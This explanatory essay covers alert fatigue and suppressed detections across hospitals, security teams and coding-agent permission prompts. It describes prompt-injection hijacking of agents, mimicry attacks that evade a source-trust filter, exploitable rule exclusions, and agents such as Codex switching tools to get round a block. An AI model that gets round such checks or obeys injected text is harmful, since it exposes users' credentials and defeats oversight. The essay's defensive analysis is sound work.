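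Context helps with real alerts. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, note that analysts need additional information to judge some behaviour. They scored each alert by its severity and by how many other alerts occurred on the same machine or account, and how varied, rare and irregularly timed those alerts were. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic may each mean little, but all three on one computer within a day could indicate an infection.

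Uetz and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of alerts from one company network and four test environments. The combined score averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for severity alone, on a scale where 1 means every real alert ranks above every false one and 0.5 is no better than chance. This kind of context helps only if attacks set off more alerts, or more varied ones, than ordinary work does. That may not hold for coding agents. The sessions on Elastic's Mac combined a login, a public tunnel and automatic startup, and may have been just a developer's project. A hijacked agent that read one credential and stopped could leave fewer traces.

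Sometimes the record already contains the useful information, but the rule doesn't use it. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five tasks, including video games and the management of a simulated online service, along with checks meant to detect when a program began to fail. The researchers then changed the programs' environments. In four of the five tasks, checks written by OpenAI's Codex missed 52% to 89% of the resulting failures.

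Most of those failures were detectable. In one of the games, a general monitor that had learned the normal range of recorded values from 20 ordinary runs missed only 5% of the failures. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics of the recorded variables to the programs' own checks also removed most of the misses. However, the experiment involved no attackers, and in three of the tasks the monitor raised alarms in 52% to 69% of the cases where the environment had changed but the program still worked. Even so, poor detection does not prove that P and Q are identical, so a security team should examine the fields it already records before deciding that nothing separates the two cases.

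A new field can also look better in a test than in use. In Leong's first set of harmless sessions, every email went to a colleague, whereas the attacks sent data outside the organisation, so the recipient's address separated the two groups perfectly. Leong then ran 200 harmless sessions in which the agent had a legitimate reason to write to a client, supplier or auditor. The agents completed 129 of these emails, and a rule that required both a memory lookup and an outside recipient still flagged 58 of them, or 45%. Ordinary business correspondence made the two groups overlap again, without any attempt by attackers to imitate it.

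### When attackers imitate the context

Attackers can create the overlap deliberately through a mimicry attack, which makes hostile activity resemble normal activity in the data the detector reads. Hossain and colleagues include this in their analysis by letting the attacker choose Q from all the methods available. Detection is then limited by the smallest TV the attacker can achieve, which may be much smaller than the TV measured on past attacks. Fields that attackers can easily fake therefore do little to help the detector distinguish hostile activity from normal activity.

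Their experiments tested a simple defence that trusts a statement according to its source, so that the user's own words count for more than a retrieved document. An attacker can get around it by planting a claim in a document. If the user later pastes that passage into the conversation, the assistant records the claim as coming from the user. These attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against a filter that relied on the source alone, and 17.5% of the time against CAPTURE, the researchers' system, which also considers the user's preference history. A record of the user's instructions to a coding agent would have the same weakness, because people paste text into their instructions too.

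Attackers could also get past CAPTURE by imitation. Across all attack types, attacks prepared in advance succeeded 11.5% of the time. An attacker who adapted to the system's released weights succeeded 24.7% of the time. Against that attacker, the simple source filter was slightly more secure, although it also rejected more of the user's genuine changes. The extra context helped, but less once the attacker knew how the system used it.

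Some features are harder to imitate than others. *Cutting the Fuse* (Wu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) studies detection from records of how programs, files and network connections affect one another. It notes that some attackers use a computer's own legitimate commands so that their activity matches normal statistics. An attacker can also easily rename a file. The paper argues that the chain of cause and effect is more reliable, because an attack needs certain programs to start others and reach certain files. It also explores retraining detectors on attacks that had escaped notice because the attacker surrounded them with harmless-looking activity. The paper describes this work as preliminary, and retraining can succeed only if the attack still leaves some trace that normal work does not.

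A hijacked agent that runs the gstack cookie import may leave no such trace, because it produces the genuine chain of programs rather than forging one. An exclusion that trusts the agent by name fails for the same reason.

A hijacked agent will find it harder to disguise where it sends data, because the stolen credentials must eventually reach the attacker. How much this helps detection depends on the agent's normal work. If the agent regularly contacts public tunnels, as on Elastic's Mac, an attacker can use the same tunnel service and the connection will look normal. If the agent needs only three known addresses, a connection to a fourth stands out. The security team can therefore improve detection by narrowing what the agent normally does, even when the team cannot find a better field to record.

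Asking the user is another way to get new information. Hossain and colleagues show that a question can beat every detector limited to the existing record, provided that asking places little burden on the user and the answers are accurate enough. In their calculation, where attacks and genuine changes are equally common and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best possible guess about identical behaviour is wrong half the time. A question is worth asking if its burden and the chance of a wrong answer add up to less than one half. The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot influence the answer. Hossain and colleagues set their assistant to ask no more than about once in 12 turns. A company whose agents read credentials 20,000 times a day would have to ask far more often, and the accuracy of the answers would depend on how much attention people still gave to the questions.

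## What repeated alerts do to the people who answer them

Hospitals offer the most evidence on how well people keep paying attention to repeated warnings. Their electronic record systems show doctors warnings about drug allergies, risky combinations and wrong doses, and log each response. Alert fatigue is the usual name for responding less to alerts after seeing many that needed no action.

PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a patient-safety primer from a US government agency, cites intensive care monitors that produced 187 warnings per patient per day. It also describes a hospitalized teenager who received 38 times the proper dose of an antibiotic, largely because colleagues had advised the prescribing doctor to "just ignore the alerts".

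### How often doctors override alerts

A doctor overrides an alert by dismissing it and continuing with the order. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates between 46% and 96%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors also checked patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. An override may be appropriate if, for example, the patient has already taken the two interacting drugs together without harm. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate overall. The share was at least 63% for drug allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts.

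One of the larger studies, the National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, covered 157,483 alerts. Doctors overrode slightly more than half, and reviewers judged 53% of those overrides appropriate. The figure was 92% for allergy alerts but only 12% for advice about patients' kidney function. Roughly a quarter of all the alerts therefore ended in an override that the reviewers thought wrong.

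A high override rate can mean that the alerts are poor or that doctors have stopped reading them. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, a clear case of poor alerts, reviewers examined 382 alerts about 20 drugs and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A doctor who dismissed all of them would nearly always have been right. The reviewers deliberately chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the figure doesn't describe alerts in general.

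*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports that doctors overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, including 98.5% of those about life-threatening reactions. Either nearly all of the serious warnings were mistaken too, or doctors were no longer telling them apart from warnings about itching and nausea.

Some of these overrides do harm patients. Five of the studies reviewed by Poly and colleagues looked for injuries from drugs, and all five found more of them after inappropriate overrides. But PSNet notes that few studies measure how much harm alert fatigue causes.

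### Overload, desensitisation and habit

Researchers have proposed two main mechanisms for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive more information than they have the time or mental capacity to sort. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to a particular alert as they get used to it. A hospital can reduce overload by removing useless alerts or simplifying the work. To counter desensitisation, it would instead retire old alerts or change how they look.

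*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The records covered three and a half years and included about 1.27 million reminders (to offer a vaccination, for example) and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

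The results partly supported the idea that clinicians accept fewer reminders when they are overloaded. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14% at four. The rate was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, so a heavy workload alone does not explain the lower acceptance rates.

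These comparisons are between clinicians, who may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which simple overload would not predict. Ancker and colleagues suspect those clinicians had sicker patients. The researchers could not check a million alerts by hand, so they used repeated alerts as a proxy for useless ones.

Ancker and colleagues found no evidence of desensitisation, but they followed only six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell only for the flu vaccination reminder, and that fall probably occurred because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, they cite an earlier trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* followed a whole hospital for 18 months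 and also found that overrides increased, particularly among doctors who received the most alerts.

A third explanation is habit. *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that doctors who get many alerts dismiss them automatically, with little conscious intention, rather than reading each one and deciding that it is irrelevant. If so, the override rate is weak evidence of whether the alerts are any good.

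In the New York data, a clinician's first response to an alert strongly predicted later responses to the same alert for the same patient, which is at least consistent with habit.

| Type of alert | Later overrides if the clinician overrode the first alert | Later overrides if the clinician accepted the first alert |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Drug alerts | 99.9% | 58.4% |

But a clinician who had a good reason to reject an alert in January may have the same reason in June. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, therefore also measured how quickly doctors responded to a new alert at a Singapore hospital, which urged them to consider removing a urinary catheter. The 1,152 doctors in the study dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts and closed 72.5% of all alerts within three seconds. The average time a doctor spent on the alert fell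 from 5.9 seconds at the first encounter to 2.4 seconds at the sixtieth.

Wang and colleagues also calculated a habit strength for each doctor, which they updated after every alert:

**new strength = old strength + α × (response − old strength)**

The response is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α at 0.05, a doctor's habit strength rises from 0 to 0.05 after one dismissal and passes 0.5 after 14 in a row. When habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds of dismissing the next alert were 64% to 81% higher. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists.

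Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove habit caused the dismissals. The catheter alert also returned every time a doctor opened the patient's record, until someone removed the catheter or gave a reason for keeping it. Doctors saw it an average of about eight times per patient. By the eighth time, a doctor could recognise the message within two seconds, which is too little time to assess the patient.

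### The trouble with measuring fatigue

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for the definitions researchers use to decide whether alert fatigue is present. Only one review contained a definition, and it used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

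Many confident claims about alert fatigue rest on weak evidence. If a hospital removes half of its alerts and reports that fatigue has fallen, it may have measured only the drop in alerts. A high override rate is also weak evidence of fatigue, since doctors should override bad alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes, but nobody has validated this measure yet.

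They also suggest a way to tell fatigue from poor judgement about one type of alert. Fatigue should raise override rates for every type, whereas misjudgement would affect some types more than others. The nearly equal rates for mild and life-threatening allergies therefore look more like fatigue than the outpatient results do, because those varied widely between types of alert.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 junior doctors in Australia, who described both overload and desensitisation. One compared dismissing alerts to "whack-a-mole". Some became careful again after making a mistake, but later went back to clicking automatically. Others did not feel fatigued by alerts they dismissed at a glance, and sometimes found them useful as quick reminders. A fast dismissal in a click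 record is therefore not always a sign of fatigue.

There is strong evidence that doctors dismiss most drug alerts, often within seconds, and that some of those dismissals are wrong. It is much less clear how much of this is due to fatigue, and by what mechanism.

### Security analysts

Research on security analysts is thinner and relies more on self-reports. Before their interviews, Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 agreed that the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems was overwhelming. Based on the interviews, the researchers warned that the tedium of checking alarms can cause burnout and eventually desensitisation. Senior managers at the participating centres helped choose the interviewees, so the sample was not random, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone's accuracy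 declined.

Alahmadi and colleagues' main example of the danger is the 2013 theft of customers' card data from Target, a US retailer. Months earlier, the company had installed a $1.6 million malware detection system. The system raised an alarm, and staff in Bangalore passed it to the security centre in Minneapolis, which took no action. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had turned that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have distrusted the alarm. They add that most security centres avoid automatic responses because false alarms could then disrupt the business. If so, false alarms can weaken a defence both by making people sceptical and by discouraging them from letting software act.

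*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that analysts were not much troubled by false positives, and that they and their managers disagreed about what was going wrong. Findings about how bad alert fatigue is may therefore depend on whom a researcher asks.

Moosmann and colleagues later showed 12 employees of a working security centre real alarms from that centre and asked whether each indicated a true problem. The analysts answered correctly in 83% of cases, so years of false alarms had not destroyed their ability to judge. But they could rarely give a correct justification. They had to explain each decision, which probably made them more careful than they would be during a normal shift.

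The missing justifications matter for alerts like the one from gstack because an analyst who recognises a harmless alert by its general appearance, without knowing why it is harmless, is likely to accept an attack that looks the same.

Ndichu and colleagues offer a formal definition of alert fatigue for security centres. They consider it present when at least one of three measures exceeds a limit that the centre has set:

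- the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision
- the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious
- the fall in analysts' accuracy since the start of the shift.

This definition has a serious gap. Suppose that one alert in 10,000 is malicious and an exhausted analyst dismisses every alert unread. The analyst has decided every alert, has never labelled a harmless one malicious and is right 99.99% of the time, so none of the three measures would reveal a problem. A useful measure has to score the response to real threats separately, as Ray and colleagues propose for medicine.

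Most centres see too few real threats to do this with ordinary records, so researchers need experiments in which they control what the analyst sees. *Cry Wolf* (2020) presents a platform and a set of alarms for such experiments, and notes that few had been published. Its premise comes from research showing that other kinds of operators perform worse when real events are rare and false alarms are common.

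### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a much larger experiment of this kind, on permission prompts for a coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, replaces most of these prompts.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment, where they approved or refused its actions. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

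In the other arm, the classifier evaluated the same 1,053 commands. The testers stopped 13.6% of them and the classifier stopped 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands the two disagreed on, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

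Requiring both the tester and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers added almost nothing as a second check, at least on these commands.

Testers also did worse as sessions got longer, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits alert fatigue. It is also closer to the measure Ray and colleagues want than most hospital data are, because refusing was always the appropriate response.

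Fatigue within the session cannot be the whole explanation, however, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have arrived with a habit of approving prompts, failed to understand the commands, or assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. Anthropic does not report whether it randomly assigned the number of prompts a tester saw before the dangerous one. If it did not, testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the outset.

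The artificial setting could have distorted the result in either direction. Testers had none of their own files or customers at stake, which probably made them less cautious than at work, but knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more cautious. The setting is less likely to have distorted the decline over a session than the 13.6% itself, because it stayed the same throughout.

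Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, in an announcement explaining why it was making that product the default. The announcement gives no false-positive rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The experiment therefore shows that people missed most of the dangerous commands, but not how much harmless work the classifier would have interrupted to catch them.

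Users of Claude Code refuse about 3% of ordinary permission prompts. If the testers refused ordinary prompts at the same rate, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. They would still have been distinguishing between the two, but far too weakly to provide much protection.

Anthropic also examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. These were not random samples, and users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the difference was in the same direction as in the experiment.

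### Commands and plans

Users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate is not in itself a mistake. Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task, so they evidently still read some of what appears on the screen.

Part of the difference probably comes from what people can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that prompts for single commands usually give the least information, often just the command on one line, while plans and previews of file changes give the most. A developer can more easily tell whether a plan matches their request than what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises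 whatever code the script contains. Among 290 reports of agents damaging files, the paper attributes 31 partly to prompts that gave users too little information and 80 partly to users who had let the agent act without asking, with some reports in both groups.

Plans are also rarer, and people reject them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring a different approach. The 39% is therefore not a detection rate, but it does suggest that people's attention depends on what they are asked as well as how often they are asked.

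In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, an independent survey of 203 users of coding agents, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found the same split within individual developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. That is a poor sign for training that relies on warnings, though perhaps the developers who use agents most both hear of more incidents and approve more prompts. The researchers had no product to defend, but the answers were self-reported and the sample was not meant to be representative.

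*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that frequent approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It should not count as evidence that a developer trusts the agent. A tool that learned from past clicks which actions to allow could therefore permanently allow actions that a person approved without paying attention.

### Dismissing an alert and approving an action

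An analyst who ignores a real attack and a developer who approves a dangerous command have both stopped looking closely, but for different reasons.

The analyst has learned that the alert is usually wrong. Ancker and colleagues mention a tendency called probability matching, in which people act on a signal about as often as acting pays off. If 7% of alerts are real, an analyst who investigates a random 7% of them will find only 7% of the real ones. More accurate alerts would help by giving the analyst a reason to investigate more of them.

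A developer who answers an agent's permission prompts has learned that the action is usually allowed. A prompt doesn't mean that anything is wrong, so a harmless one isn't a false alarm. The developer also wants the task finished, and refusing a command delays it. If the developer doesn't answer, the agent waits and no harm follows, whereas an analyst who ignores an alert may leave an intruder active. A better detector would help the developer only if it removed most of the harmless prompts or showed why a particular prompt was different.

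A persistent benign positive combines the two situations. Suppose an analyst has closed 50 alerts about the gstack cookie import. The rule was right each time, so the analyst has no reason to doubt it. But the analyst has also learned that the company allows agents to decrypt browser logins, so the fifty-first alert looks like one more permitted import, even if an attacker has hijacked the agent. A more accurate rule would not change that response, because the analyst already believes the alert.

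## How alerts get switched off

When the same harmless alert has come back fifty times, somebody usually asks whoever maintains the detection rule to stop it. The maintainer may be an engineer on the company's security team, an employee of the security software vendor, or a contributor to a public collection of rules. For the gstack alert, the maintainer would have five options.

| Option | Effect on the alert | Drawback |
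|---|---|---|
| Remove the source | Agents stop decrypting saved logins, so the harmless alerts end | Somebody else decides what agents may do |
| Rewrite the rule | The rule fires only on reads that look hostile | The work is slow, needs new testing, and fails if the records are identical |
| Lower the severity | The alert moves down the queue | The number of alerts stays the same |
| Delete the rule | Every alert of this kind ends | Ordinary infostealers also go unnoticed |
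| Add an exclusion | Alerts end when the agent's browser tool makes the request | An attacker who uses that tool goes unnoticed |

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran go through much the same list in their study of how rules change, and call the exclusion "the rational choice". It takes little effort and covers only one circumstance, so the rule still catches everything else. Lowering the severity achieves little by comparison, unless analysts stop reading low-severity alerts, in which case the team has in effect deleted the rule without deciding to.

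Only the first option removes both the danger and the alerts, but Dhananjeyan and Kumaran note that it is "rarely within their authority". In the gstack case, the developer who installed the skill makes that decision. The maintainer could ask the developer's team to use a separate test login, but that means persuading people who never see the alerts to give up a convenient tool. An exclusion needs nobody else's agreement and can take effect the same day. A maintainer who works for a software vendor is even further removed from the decision and may not know which agents a customer runs.

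The number of alerts adds to the pressure to switch them off. Alerts involving AI tools were multiplying at the companies Fishbein studied, and a maintainer who had to negotiate with a different team over each source would soon fall behind.

### What an exclusion changes

A real example comes from SigmaHQ, the main public collection of rules in the Sigma format. One of its rules watches for anyone who deletes or disables the scheduled tasks that help protect a Windows computer. In December 2022 a maintainer added an exclusion. In simplified form, the rule now reads:

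```
alert if  the event is "task deleted" or "task disabled"
     and  the task name contains "Windows Defender" or "BitLocker" or ...
     and  not (the account name ends in "$")        <- the new line
```

Account names that end in a dollar sign belong to computers rather than people. In a comment, the maintainer explains that upgrades of Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, remove its tasks and then put them back, which set off false alarms. The first two conditions are unchanged, but the rule no longer fires when a computer account deletes the tasks, even if an intruder controls that account. Neither the rule nor the collection records when anyone should reconsider the exclusion.

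Some exclusions are even smaller edits. Another SigmaHQ rule detects programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins, because attackers steal passwords from it. In a one-line change in November 2021, a maintainer added the path of a Windows program, taskhostw.exe, to the rule's existing list of exceptions. The rule's logic looked the same as before.

Adding an exclusion can be easier than removing one. Many older rules apply every exclusion whose name matches a pattern, so a maintainer only has to write a new one with a matching name. To remove it, someone must find out why it was added, whether that reason still applies, and whether anything now depends on it.

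### Nine years of exclusions

Companies seldom let researchers see their detection rules because the rules reveal what the companies can and cannot detect. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran therefore used SigmaHQ, whose version history preserves every edit. They examined 2,355 rules whose detection logic had changed at least once between December 2016 and April 2026, with 8,234 revisions to that logic in total.

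A program compared each version of a rule with the one before it, using three counts:

- **E:** the number of tests that follow a "not"
- **V:** the number of values listed in those tests
- **S:** the number of tests that select what the rule should match.

A revision counted as an added exclusion if S did not rise and either E rose or E stayed the same while V rose. The condition on S leaves out revisions that extended a rule to a new kind of event and added an exception to make the extension usable. Conversely, a revision counted as a withdrawal if the exclusions shrank and S did not rise.

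By this test, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more exclusions than they started with and 37 ended up with fewer. The ratio of additions to removals is still 4.9 to 1 without the 20 busiest days, so a few days of mass editing do not explain the result. The average number of exclusions per rule also rose, from under 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 in 2026, so the growth of the collection does not explain it either.

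Maintainers also add exclusions late. The typical rule was 492 days old when one was added, so many exclusions are not part of the early adjustment that any new rule needs.

Most exclusions stay in place once added. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could measure how long 1,584 of them lasted, and maintainers had removed 203 of these by April 2026. Many of the rest were less than three years old, so the researchers used survival analysis, a method from medical research that counts each case for as long as there are records of it.

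| Time since the exclusion was added | Estimated share still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

The true shares may be higher, because the program treated an exclusion as removed once the counts fell back to their earlier level, even if the maintainer had removed a different exclusion from the same rule.

One rule's history shows how temporary exclusions become permanent. The rule fires when a program loads vss_ps.dll, a Windows component for working with disk snapshots called shadow copies. Backup software does this routinely, but ransomware also does it just before encrypting a victim's files. The rule gained 27 exclusions, of which 24 were still in force in April 2026, and maintainers had changed only the spelling of the other three.

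In October 2022 this rule gained an exclusion for everything in the Program Files folders, where Windows keeps most installed applications. According to a comment beside it, each organisation should replace this with exclusions for only the applications that need them. Three and a half years later the exclusion was unchanged, and organisations that copy the rule without reading the comment exclude the whole folder.

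### How far to trust the count

The program makes mistakes. One of the researchers checked 120 revisions by hand and could not classify 27 of them. Among the revisions that the program had labelled as added exclusions, the researcher could judge 58 and confirmed 48, or 83%. At that rate, about 1,359 of the 1,642 additions it labelled are real. The program also appears to find about 91% of the real additions. Nobody repeated the check, so it is unclear how often a second person would have agreed.

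Some errors make the imbalance look smaller than it is. For example, if a maintainer replaces two named programs in a rule's list of exceptions with an entire folder, the list gets shorter, so the change counts as a withdrawal even though the rule now ignores more.

A more basic limit is that the study covers a public collection of rules, not any company's live system. SigmaHQ's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, while a company's own team adjusts rules to one network and may review them more or less often. The findings apply most directly to organisations that use the public rules with few changes.

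Those organisations can also inherit exclusions they don't need. An exclusion written for one company's backup software also applies at companies that have never used that software, where it can hide attacks but doesn't prevent any false alarms. Similarly, if a public rule for detecting credential theft gained an exclusion for a popular coding agent, the exclusion would have no legitimate use at a company that had banned the agent.

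A long-lived exclusion can still be justified. If the backup software is still running, the reason for excluding it still holds, and any list of lasting exclusions will grow. The study can identify which exclusions remain in place, but not which should have been withdrawn, because that depends on what each organisation runs.

### Why nobody looks again

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran propose that exclusions persist because people usually review a rule when it fires. An exclusion stops the rule from firing in one circumstance, which removes the event that would have led someone to review the exclusion. Meanwhile, the rule keeps firing in other circumstances and appears to work properly.

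They offer this as an explanation that fits the data, but they did not measure it. Of the removals, 52% came within six months and 76% within a year, after which exclusions almost never disappeared. This pattern would be expected if people notice an exclusion only while the edit is fresh, but also if maintainers quickly correct their mistakes and the remaining exclusions are mostly sound.

A second comparison was meant to test whether maintainers prioritize the exclusions that matter most. SigmaHQ has only one rule for some attack techniques, so if that rule has a gap, no other rule covers it. Maintainers had kept 89% of the exclusions on such rules (63 of 71) and 86% of those on rules with a backup (1,093 of 1,268). This difference could easily be due to chance, but the first group had only eight removals, too few to rule out a moderate difference in how long exclusions last.

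The explanation is more convincing for a persistent benign positive than for exclusions in general. If the gstack alert is switched off, the cookie imports continue and the agent can still decrypt logins, but the security team loses its only regular reminder of this. The team then has less reason to ask the developers for a safer arrangement, and the developers have no reason to offer one.

### Which exclusions to review first

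Telling a team to review every exclusion is of little use when it has thousands. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest sorting exclusions by what an attacker would need to satisfy them and how much they cover, both of which anyone can read from the rule.

Of 5,336 file paths and file names in the SigmaHQ exclusions, a program without administrator rights could satisfy 64.1% just by using a suitable file name or location. If a rule ignores any program whose path ends in "\backup.exe", an attacker can name the malware backup.exe. Even a longer ending such as "\Windows\System32\csrss.exe" gives no protection, because an attacker can create folders with those names inside the user's own folder. Another 33.0% named protected locations, where an attacker would need elevated rights to place a file.

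| | Names a specific file | Covers a folder or a broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| **An unprivileged program can satisfy it** | 50.5% | 12.3% (review first) |
| **An attacker needs elevated rights** | 18.4% (leave alone) | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% fall outside these four groups. The criterion cuts the first round of review to 657 entries and sets aside 984 that are precise and hard to abuse. The 64.1% figure probably overstates how many exclusions an attacker could use, because the researchers classified each path separately, and some paths belong to exclusions with further conditions that the attacker would also have to meet. But the general weakness is real, and the researchers cite a 2024 experiment in which Uetz and others evaded nearly half of a set of widely used rules in a company's live network.

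The criterion misses a risk with AI agents because it measures how hard it is for an outsider to meet an exclusion's conditions, and a hijacked agent already meets them. Suppose a company installs its coding agent in a protected folder and excludes only that exact program from the rule against credential theft. Under the criterion, this exclusion is among the 18.4% to leave alone. An infostealer would need elevated rights to use it, but a prompt injection would not, because the attacker's instructions would run through the genuine agent. A review of exclusions that name agents therefore also has to consider what text the agent reads and what it can do.

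Dhananjeyan and Kumaran recommend three changes to how teams add exclusions:

- Give each exclusion an expiry or review date. Microsoft's Sentinel already does this for its automatic exceptions.
- Show the maintainer, before the change takes effect, whether any other rule covers the same technique.
- Require a justification for exclusions that are both broad and easy to satisfy.

At least one SigmaHQ maintainer has tightened exclusions without such a requirement, replacing five exclusions for bare file names, including chrome.exe and firefox.exe, with three full paths. An expiry date would also help with the gstack alert, because the alert would return and someone would again have to decide whether agents should be decrypting logins.

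### Standing approvals for coding agents

Users of coding agents face a similar choice when permission prompts keep interrupting them. They can answer every prompt, or they can write a standing approval, a line in the settings that lets the agent run certain commands without asking. In Claude Code, one common kind works like this:

```
before the agent runs a shell command:
    ask the user, unless the command starts with "python"
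```

The exception for Python is broader than it looks because Python is an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. One line of Python can delete files, start other programs or send data to another computer. Once the user has approved Python, the agent can use it to delete a folder without a prompt. This can happen even if the agent hasn't been hijacked and isn't trying to avoid the prompt, because agents often try another method when the first one fails, as Codex did when it switched download tools after a block.

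Anthropic published figures on these settings in August 2026, based on people who use Claude Code from the command line:

- 49.5% of active users had written a standing approval for shell commands by June.
- 5% had approved every shell command, and another 43% had approved an interpreter such as Python or Node.js, which is nearly the same in practice.
- 62% had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.
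- 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with standing approvals. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote an approval wrote one that allowed nearly anything to run. If they are shares of only those with approvals, about 24% of all users had one that broad. Either way, the practice was spreading by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

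The other two figures measure different things. The 62% includes people who tried bypass mode once or permanently approved a harmless command, so it does not describe how most people usually work. The 25% is a share of sessions, and a few heavy users could account for much of it.

Users probably switch alerts off mainly for convenience. They approve nearly every prompt anyway, so a standing approval seems to save time without changing the outcome. Gusto, a payroll company that Anthropic presents as a satisfied customer, says prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely.

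A standing approval has the same logical form as an exclusion, and it also removes the event that might lead someone to reconsider it. Anthropic gives no figures on how long users keep their approvals, so it is unclear whether they last as long as SigmaHQ's exclusions. In auto mode, Claude Code ignores the broadest approvals, which would otherwise let commands skip the classifier. But it leaves them in the settings file, and they apply again as soon as the user leaves auto mode.

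A maintainer who adds an exclusion doesn't control the agent's permissions, and the exclusion doesn't change them. A user who writes a standing approval does control those permissions, at least on that computer, and gives up the chance to refuse an action before it happens. The user could instead approve a narrower command, such as the one that runs the project's tests. On a company computer, the security software may still detect a dangerous action that the user approved in advance, unless the company has also excluded the agent from the relevant rule.

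### The Tempe crash

A fatal accident in 2018 shows what can happen when engineers suppress a safety response because it is too often wrong. On the evening of 18 March, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with one human operator on board. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

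Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take very hard braking, above 7 metres per second squared, or a very sudden change in braking. It then held back any braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over during that second.

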